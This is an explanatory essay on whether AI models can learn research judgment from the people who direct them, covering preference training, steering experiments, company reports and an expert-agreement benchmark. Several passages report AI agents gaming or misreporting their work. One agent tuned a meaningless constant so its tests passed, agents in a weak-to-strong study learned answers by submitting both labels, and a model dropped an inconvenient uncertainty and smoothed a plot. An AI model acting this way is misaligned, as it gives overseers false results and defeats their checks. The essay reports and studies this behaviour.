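# Can AI Models Acquire the Research Judgment of the People Who Direct Them?

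## What research taste is and how training could pass it on

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and reject results or ideas that only look good. Scientists have long used the phrase about one another, and machine learning researchers now apply it to large language models. They do so because models working as agents (searching the literature, writing and running code, drafting papers) do a growing share of research work, while people still make most of the decisions about its direction. Steering means the decisions a person makes while an AI system does the work: setting the goal, choosing among options, redirecting, stopping and rejecting. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

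In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, guided Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. Schwartz recounts in *vibe physics* that the rules allowed only typed instructions, with no direct editing of files. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to repair the prediction there. Deciding what to work on is called problem selection, and Schwartz chose this problem partly because it bears on the foundations of quantum theory. Schwartz also chose it because it was the kind of well-defined project a second-year graduate student gets, one that Schwartz could do alone and so could check at every step.

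Claude produced a professional-looking draft within days. It contained many mistakes, and the model did not know which checks would expose them. Schwartz did, and named the ones that are standard in the field, such as whether the formula reduces to known results in simpler limits. Each check turned up bugs, and Claude ran each in about five minutes. Knowing which check to order is experimental taste, the part of research taste that decides, for a fixed problem, which experiment to run next and what its result means. (A test of a calculation counts as an experiment here.)

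Screening is the part of research taste that rejects plausible but flawed or unimportant outputs. For example, Schwartz threw out a plot whose uncertainty bands looked excellent. Schwartz had asked for three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it was large and then smoothed the curve. Claude made a worse error in the formula on which the whole paper relied, which it had taken from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this error at first and needed hours to confirm it. The instruction that fixed it was two sentences long, so a transcript of the project would include the instruction but not the hours spent confirming the error.

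This is one project with a model that is now a year old. Schwartz concluded at the time that models lack a sense of which approaches will be fruitful before they try them, but that may no longer be true. The three kinds of decision are still a good way to sort current definitions.

### What the definitions cover

The oldest of these definitions comes from W. I. B. Beveridge, a Cambridge animal pathologist. *On Scientific Taste*, by Popova, excerpts his 1957 book *The Art of Scientific Investigation*, which describes taste as a feeling that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why". Taste helps a scientist choose profitable subjects, recognise promising clues, discard hypotheses that need too many modifications, and form an opinion of a discovery before the evidence is decisive. This definition covers all three parts, but Beveridge doesn't give a way to measure any of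 them. Only results show whether a scientist's feeling is reliable, and a scientist makes few large choices in a career, so good taste and good luck are hard to tell apart.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years. A judge's score is the share of paper pairs, matched by field and date, in which it picks the paper with the higher impact. Citations are a proxy for the quality of research. A paper whose importance emerges late looks poor by this measure for years, and an idea has no citations until someone carries it out and publishes it. The definition also leaves little room for experimental taste, and Tong and colleagues list the feasibility of experimental designs among the things a broader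 definition might include.

Some AI safety researchers split taste into a strategic part, picking which mountain to climb, and a tactical part, choosing how to climb it. These correspond fairly well to problem selection and experimental taste. Schwartz's decision to throw out the plot doesn't clearly fit either part.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, comes closest to the three parts, defining research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance and measures only the other two abilities. The score is a compute multiplier, which is how many times more experimental computing an expert would need to reach the same result as the researcher being tested. The best model they tested outperformed the experts on this measure. Interpreting results includes some screening, such as noticing that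 an improvement is just noise. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a researcher would reject a sound result because nobody needs it, since the task already defines what counts as progress.

All four definitions grade choices one at a time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead treats taste as a property of the whole set of ideas a source produces, since each idea can be reasonable while the set is narrow. It reports that ideas from language models cover a narrower range than human ones. In an example from Kanke, four of the larger models read the same paper on faster text generation and proposed follow-up experiments, each working once as a single researcher and once as a team. The same check came first in all eight sets of proposals. It may well have been a good check, but a field that took its agenda from these models would have duplicated the work.

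### How judgment can get into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text and code. In some of that text, scientists explain why a question matters and what they did about it. Beveridge thought that people could cultivate taste by reading about how discoveries were made, so a model could plausibly pick up some of it the same way. But Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that publishing favours conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory. Publishing also omits tacit knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's ability to recognise a result that looks too clean.

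A second route is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of what an expert did in a given situation, and training makes the model more likely to do the same. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that this training provides no signal towards behaviour that the examples don't contain. Each example also shows the option the expert chose, but usually none of the options they passed over.

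Preference pairs fill that gap. A preference pair is two items with a label saying which one a person or a community preferred. Few people can say what a research proposal is worth on a scale from one to a hundred, but many can say which of two they would rather fund. To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard choice. Each item has a hidden strength, here written as a score r, and the labels are a noisy reflection of it:

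P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose proposal A scores 2.0 and proposal B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that judges will prefer A 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result because only the difference matters, and equal scores give 50%.

A reward model learns to produce these scores from the text of the items. Training goes through labelled pairs one at a time and adjusts the model to make the observed labels more probable. If a judge preferred A, the scores above were nearly right and the adjustment is small. If the judge preferred B, which the formula gave only an 18% chance, the push on the scores is about four and a half times as strong and in the opposite direction. Disagreement between judges pulls the two scores together, so a small gap can mean either that the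 judges found the choice close or that they were divided, and the scores can't be used to distinguish the two cases. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that giving each item a single score also rules out circular preferences. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

The reward model can then train a second model through reinforcement learning. For example, the second model might read a paper and propose several follow-up studies. The reward model scores the proposals, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of papers. Tong and colleagues train a model to propose ideas in roughly this way, with citations supplying the original labels. The method is cheap because no person has to read the proposals, but this also means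 that the reward model stands in for the judges on ideas they never saw.

Developers normally add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the model they started with. Li and Liu show that, in the ideal case, training then multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the original model is ten times as likely to write B as A, then with β at 0.5 their score difference of 1.5 multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(1.5/0.5), about 20, and A ends up twice as likely as B. With β at 1.5, the factor is only about 2.7, and B stays ahead by almost four to one.

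### Transfer and elicitation

In that example, the model could already write proposal A, and training made it do so more often. Elicitation is prompting or light training that makes a model use judgment it already had, while transfer is training that gives it judgment it lacked. The two can look identical in the model's outputs.

Li and Liu draw the line at what a model can produce in practice, given a realistic number of attempts. A good proposal that turns up once in a hundred tries is within reach, so training that makes it common is elicitation, however large the gain on a benchmark. If A had started out a billion times less likely than B, with β at 0.5, the score difference would have to exceed 10, compared with 1.5 in the example. The model would also almost never write A during training, so the reward model would almost never score it. Something else has to bring A within reach, such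 as a search procedure, new information, or examples from a more capable source. The name of the method doesn't determine whether training is elicitation, because imitating a stronger model's work can teach something new, while reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty may only amplify what was there.

Accuracy also can't show whether training elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can give the same score before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring, in bits, how much predictive information the model absorbs from the training labels. If training on experts' choices mostly elicits research taste the model already has, a few examples or a better prompt might work as well, and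 the result can be no better than what the model had already learned. If training transfers taste from the experts, their labels supply information the model lacked, and the quality and number of those labels matter a great deal.

### Why automatic checks leave out the choice of problem

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code and proof assistants do for proofs. Such rewards have driven large gains in mathematics and programming, and they avoid the errors of a reward model trained on people's opinions. But someone still has to choose the question, and these checks don't measure whether it was worth asking. A proof assistant accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is important or dull.

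Bisht and colleagues give an example from battery research. Existing systems can generate candidate materials to meet whatever property a scientist specifies, but the scientist still has to decide whether to specify ionic conductivity, stability at the interfaces or ease of manufacture. That choice depends on which of these is holding the field back. They add that feedback in the natural sciences is slow, since a synthesis attempt sometimes takes months and its result then needs interpretation.

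Experimental taste is easier to reward automatically than taste in choosing research problems. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find points where two attempts at the same task diverged, hide what happened next, and ask a model which choice was better. Most of the correct answers come from the recorded outcomes. This works because both attempts share a task and a measure of success. Two different research problems share neither, so comparing them requires a person's opinion or a proxy such as citations.

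Even when the problem is fixed, a wrong solution can pass the tests. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising an agent that wrote software for predicting how galaxies cluster. Two of the software's nine outputs were off by 1–2%. The agent inserted a constant and set it to 0.27, the value that gave the smallest error, and the software then passed every test. Nguyen asked what the constant corresponded to in the theory. It had no counterpart there, and it would have given wrong predictions for a universe with slightly different parameters. A reward based on those tests would have reinforced adding the constant.

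### The ideas nobody wrote down

If models have to learn problem selection by comparing pairs of ideas, someone has to supply the weaker idea in each pair, and few of those are published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Someone at least thought those ideas were worth testing, whereas ideas that researchers dismiss in casual conversation leave no record.

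The history of a project's code preserves a little more. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for public code with a usable record of changes from before publication. They found 599 such projects, about 4% of the papers, and extracted 13,271 research decisions from them. The projects' researchers later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%. The roughly 1,500 abandoned choices include only ideas that someone had already programmed.

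Records of failed experiments can be useful training data. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites a study on synthesizing crystalline materials in which a model trained on past reactions, including failed ones, recommended conditions that succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by human experts. This is evidence about experimental taste within one kind of chemistry, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much the failures contributed. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls for machine-readable databases of null results that include the hypothesis, protocol and outcome of each experiment. Such databases would help models learn from experiments people ran, but would help much less with problems they declined to take up.

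AI laboratories can routinely log such refusals. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), an agent acting as principal investigator rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours, with written criticism, before accepting a revised version of one it had rejected. Few human groups keep a record like that. But because the agent was itself a model, another model trained on the log would learn a model's taste rather than a person's.

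## What people contribute when they direct AI research

Schwartz's corrections clearly improved the paper on the Sudakov shoulder, but it is hard to say by how much. Claude might have caught some of the errors unaided if a script had told it every evening to check its formulas against known limits. It might also have gone on smoothing curves for a month. One project with Schwartz present throughout can't settle this, because the human contribution is a difference between two results:

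human contribution = quality with steering − quality without steering

Measuring what a person contributes requires comparing the same system's results with and without that person's direction, on the same problem and with the same budget. An account of a successful collaboration gives only the result with direction, and people rarely write up the collaborations that went nowhere. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) points out a related problem with well-known demonstrations of AI scientists, which is that people chose the research area and selected which outputs to show.

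On this definition, a person's contribution shrinks when the model improves, even if the person's judgment is unchanged. It is negative if the instructions make the work worse. Its size also depends on what the unsteered system is given. If a physicist tells a model that a plot looks wrong, some of the benefit may come from the physicist's insight and some from the model looking again. Comparing this with a run that has only a fixed reminder to double-check everything would separate the two. Research runs also vary a lot, so a fair comparison needs several of each kind. That is hard to do when a run takes a week, which is probably why so few of these comparisons exist.

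### How much selection alone can be worth

A lot of steering is choosing from a list, and the value of a choice is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a model proposes 16 research ideas. Each has a true value, which is what it would turn out to be worth if someone carried it out, and these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A person rates all 16 ideas and picks the one with the highest rating. Let r be the correlation between the ratings and the true values, which is 0 for someone guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

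The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rating should be about that far above the average rating. But ratings are only partly informative, and an idea's expected true value is r times its rating. The chosen idea is therefore expected to be worth 1.77r standard deviations more than the average idea. That is 0.53 standard deviations if r is 0.3, which is about the 70th percentile of ideas, and 1.06 if r is 0.6, about the 86th percentile.

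| Correlation r | 4 ideas | 16 ideas | 64 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Even mediocre judgment helps in choosing among ideas, and better judgment helps much more than a longer list of ideas. Someone whose ratings correlate with the ideas' actual quality at r = 0.3 would need about 3,000 ideas to choose from to do as well as someone with an r of 0.6 does with 16.

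These figures compare a judge's choice with a random draw. The person's contribution is smaller than they suggest, because without the person the model would choose. If the model's ratings have an r of 0.3 and the person's have an r of 0.6, the person adds 0.53. If both have an r of 0.6, replacing the model with the person adds nothing, but averaging their ratings would still help if they make different mistakes. With independent errors, the combined r is about 0.73, and the chosen idea improves from 1.06 to about 1.29. The gain would be smaller if the model had learned its taste from the same person, because it would share many of that person's errors.

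The calculation also assumes that the ideas differ. If all 16 are variations on one theme and their values vary only half as much, every number in the table halves. This matters because in the best experiment so far, people seem to have helped mainly by making the ideas more varied.

### Nine agents with and without starting directions

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and keeps the rest. The closest thing to an ablation of human steering comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). It describes teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked in parallel on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This resembles the position of people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the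 weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong one to 70% scores 0.5.

The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. In one condition, each of the nine began with a different, loosely worded research direction. In the other, the nine began with none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Its best method reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. (This second comparison is less informative about steering, since the people were adjusting known methods while the agents could invent new ones.)

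The starting directions helped, but this may be because they kept the agents working on different methods rather than because they contained good judgment. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training or data filtering. They measured how evenly the agents spread over the families using Shannon entropy, which is about 3.2 bits when nine agents are in nine different families and zero when all nine are in the same one. Agents without directions soon crowded into a few families, while agents with directions stayed spread out.

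Perhaps any nine different directions would have done as well, even nine chosen at random. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, calling it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". In support of it, they observe that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had screened directions by their own expectations, they would have thrown out productive ones, so their r was probably not high, at least on this problem.

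Testing a team that takes its directions from a model would help to settle the question. The authors tried something similar during development. They had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance, and agents working from the pool did much worse. But Claude's ideas were specific, while the authors' directions were vague and left the agents free to change course after an early failure. The trial changed both who wrote the ideas and how specific they were, so it can't show that people write better directions than Claude does.

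Some human direction made the agents' research worse. When researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, in which every idea went through planning, coding and a full training run, the agents did worse than with no workflow. Without one, they first designed a quick, small test of the assumption behind an idea, and ran full training only if the assumption held up. The fixed workflow led them to skip this test. This evidence comes from development runs, not a full-scale comparison, but it suggests that human direction worsened the agents' judgment about experiments in this case.

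People proposed directions for this research, but they also built the test and defended it against cheating. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called proposing directions the only meaningful human role. The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For example, they learned the right answer to a test question by submitting both possible labels and seeing which scored higher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

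Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' ideas, developed on chat data, on mathematics and code. One worked on both and the other only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The score of 0.97 alone would have suggested much better results. Throughout, humans decided what to measure and whether a high score meant anything, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift to these decisions.

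A very short direction can have a large effect. Fujimura built a system in which the agent formulates its own research question within an area that the instructions set in one or two sentences. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the questions. Fujimura used these runs to settle on an area. The system then produced five papers on a laptop with no further research input from people, and AI reviewers rated them at or near the level of a conference workshop. The shifts in topic don't show whether Fujimura's choice of area also made the papers better.

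### Research questions handed over whole

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the second term of the subtraction, quality without steering. The team took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resembles its usual data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote those submissions also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

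They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

Engineering problems were not why the agents' research fell short. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in the software that ran the agents. The agents' first ideas weren't bad either. Both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches.

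The agents went wrong in testing their hypotheses. They used small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped an idea when such a test failed. Because they began with the most ambitious hypothesis each time, they ended up with the weakest. They then wrote up the failures as findings. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal was useful. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the results reflected decisions made after the fact.

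The agents also stopped exploring early. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A small, noisy experiment is like a rating with a low r, and the agents had enough money left to run better experiments.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which told them what was wrong. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed these objections among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded to a basic flaw by adding a caveat, when a human supervisor might have told them to throw away the dataset and start again.

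Nobody gave the agents that advice, so the study doesn't measure how much it would have helped. People intervened three times, to fix the software bug, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft, but the papers were still clear rejections. The extension was a little like the fixed reminder described earlier, since it gave the agents another chance without telling them what to change.

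Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the results could well differ.

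Wen and colleagues' agents had a numerical score to raise, and they cheated. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents only a research question and some critical reviews, and found no significant cheating, but the agents gave up their more marketable claims too readily. People seem to be needed in both settings, to question high scores in the first and the agents' decisions to abandon claims in the second.

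### What the AI companies report

AI companies can observe far more of this work than any outside study, although they publish only some of what they see. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Research tasks at OpenAI | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
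|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are some evidence of how much people contribute, because steering during a task contributed nothing if the agent finished it alone. They are less informative about the other tasks, since one that needed a single hint counts the same as one the researcher had to redo. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The figures understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to hand over only what agents do well.

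The estimates differ widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Monitoring a run requires noticing that something looks wrong, which is a modest kind of screening, while writing serving code is engineering. The results therefore don't fit the common idea that models do the engineering and people supply the judgment. Serving code may be hard for agents because it has to fit into a large existing system, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents could build everything from scratch.

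OpenAI nevertheless maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). That could be true whether agents complete few or most tasks unaided, because someone chose the tasks before the agents began.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it is 1.4 times when they include models from other companies. They tentatively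 attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

This estimate is also counterfactual, but it removes the AI and keeps the staff. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. The estimate doesn't measure how fast the AI would move without the staff, and the two contributions needn't add up to 100%. If progress requires both a person to choose the experiment and an agent to run it, removing either one stops the work.

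METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If human decisions were holding the company back, they should appear as a bottleneck, so this is some evidence that the people making them can keep up with the agents for now. Outsiders can't easily evaluate the finding, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions covered the analysis of various bottlenecks, where a shortage of human judgment would be most visible.

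### The route to the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result of human–AI collaboration so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

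It took a great deal of taste to choose an approach to this problem, but little to choose the problem itself, which mathematicians have regarded as central for 150 years. By Alpöge's account, the plan was to combine two quite different ideas, one of them already new and surprising, that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting. Alpöge then guided the work to a situation in the real problem that resembled the toy one.

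The argument was modelled on a method by the mathematician Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields. The method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart, and Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to differentiate a whole number. An important human contribution was to recognise that the argument needed such a counterpart and to keep searching for it.

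Claude supplied much of what filled the gap. The ideas from the toy setting pointed towards chains of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind. Each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the number of lifts should be the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge considers this suggestion the most likely of tens of such moments to astonish other mathematicians. Claude also had technical mastery of areas in which Alpöge claims little, and near the end it was well ahead.

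The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a computer did much of the screening. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran four machine checks on all 175,187 files, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that they finished without errors. A checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so Rubinstein had to explain why the formal statements match the Riemann hypothesis. People's understanding of the proof lags behind the checking. Alpöge released it before mastering the mathematics around it, and Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three companies' models, was still a draft at 265 pages.

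Nobody knows what Claude would have done if someone had just told it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It might have got nowhere without the toy setting, or it might have found a shorter proof, since Alpöge suspects that some of the human choices were strange and made the argument longer than necessary. The record of who did what is also imperfect, because it rests on Alpöge's memory and on a timeline that Claude compiled afterwards. For the parts where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was partly paraphrasing Claude's summary.

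### Which decisions have moved

Models have taken over decisions within an experiment more than any other research decisions. Agents now routinely choose settings, diagnose failed runs and decide what to try next when they have a score to measure their progress. In the Riemann project, Claude also made some of the deep technical choices. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could choose the next experiment, but they were poor at judging whether an experiment was good enough to justify abandoning an idea.

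Models have improved much less at deciding what counts as success. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more here because Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to limit automated research. If models remain bad at it, faster agents will mostly increase the demand for people who can design useful evaluations.

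It is hard to tell whether problem selection requires a person, because in most of these studies a person chose the problem before the measurements began. Fujimura's agents did choose their own problems, but within an area that a person set, and the evidence of quality comes from AI reviewers. People still choose most of the problems, but this may be due as much to habit and study design as to any inability of the models.

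Good problem selection also matters more when models supply more candidate ideas. If a laboratory can test only one idea, going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the expected value of its choice from 1.06 to 1.41 standard deviations when the correlation (r) between a scientist's ratings and the ideas' true value is 0.6. When r is 0.3, the expected value rises only from 0.53 to 0.70. Scientists with the best judgment gain the most from a longer list, and someone who chooses at random gains nothing.

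## Testing models against expert judgment

Anyone who lets a model choose among research proposals would want to know how well its ratings track the proposals' real value (r in the earlier selection example). The obvious way to estimate r is to count how often models and experts agree about the same proposals, but experts often disagree with one another. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Two researchers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

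A benchmark built on such labels would measure very little. Much of the work on the TASTE benchmark therefore went into finding pairs of proposals on which experts agree.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The team started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have prompted it. The team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own, ending up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Automated grading, with some human review, narrowed these to three per question, or 135 in total, which the model then polished.

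Suppose, to invent an example, that researchers want to know how long a conversation can get before a careful chatbot becomes careless. Proposal A would test twenty chatbots in conversations of different lengths and chart the results. Proposal B would take long conversations in which a chatbot became careless and edit them, shortening some and removing the user's arguments from others, to find out whether length or persuasion caused the carelessness. Proposal A is easy and sure to produce a result, while Proposal B could explain more, but only if the carelessness recurs when researchers replay the conversation.

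Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the real proposals, and four worked on each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher), and they reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own scores. Since the two pairs on each question didn't confer, the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

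Preferences held with strong confidence after discussion matched the other pair's 68% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Strong confidence alone didn't help much either, with 59% agreement before discussion. Only the combination was clearly better than chance, and it covered less than a fifth of the comparisons. Perhaps people are better at knowing when to be confident once someone has challenged them. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores, which gave 57% agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something that averaging does not.

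For the benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The proposals could come from different questions, since all the scores used the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

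These filters select for easy pairs as well as careful raters, so the benchmark leaves out the close calls, which may well be where people most want advice.

### Why the experts disagreed

The team recorded the discussions, and Anthropic's model Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
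| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Ambiguity over how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Some of these disagreements are easy to fix. If a researcher marks down proposal B because they think it involves training a new chatbot, a partner can correct them in a minute. A partner can just as quickly tell a researcher who likes proposal A that someone has already published the chart. Misreadings and gaps in knowledge account for about a quarter of the disagreements.

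The two largest causes, which together account for 44%, are harder to remove. If two researchers disagree about whether the slips will recur on replay, only running the experiment can settle it. And a researcher who cares most about tractability can fully understand B and still prefer A, in which case there may be no correct label for a model to match.

The proposals were also fairly similar. They all came from one model and went through the same selection and polishing, and only 20 of the researchers' 1,071 scores were 5s. Experts would probably agree more often about a set that included both terrible and brilliant proposals.

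Experts' preferences also reflect their position in their field. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a far larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled theirs and valued an idea's likelihood of being true more than its novelty. A model that disagrees with such ratings isn't always wrong. Automated judges agreed only weakly with these scientists too, so the difficulty isn't limited to AI safety.

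### The highest score a perfect judge could expect

Interpreting a model's score on TASTE requires knowing how well another expert would do. For many of the 92 pairs, no uninvolved researcher had scored both proposals, so the team simulated one. For each proposal, it drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. This is like comparing scores from two people who each read one proposal. The simulated preferences matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time across the 85 pairs that didn't end in a tie.

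The 77% isn't the most that a judge could achieve. That maximum is the agreement ceiling, the highest score a judge can expect on a test whose labels come from people who disagree with one another. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

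agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87. A perfect judge always picks the better proposal, but the label is right only 87% of the time, so the perfect judge scores about 87%. A model that picks the better proposal with probability q matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Fable 5 had the best score on the benchmark, 60%. With p at 0.87, this implies a q of about 0.64. Under these assumptions, Fable 5 picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher.

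The filtering was necessary because, by the same formula, the original 53% agreement implies a p of only 0.62, so even a perfect judge would score about 62% on the unfiltered labels. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the selection example, a judge who gets 62% of pairs right has an r of about 0.37. If that is roughly right, an expert who reads a proposal quickly and alone is only slightly better than the mediocre judge in that example, whose r was 0.3.

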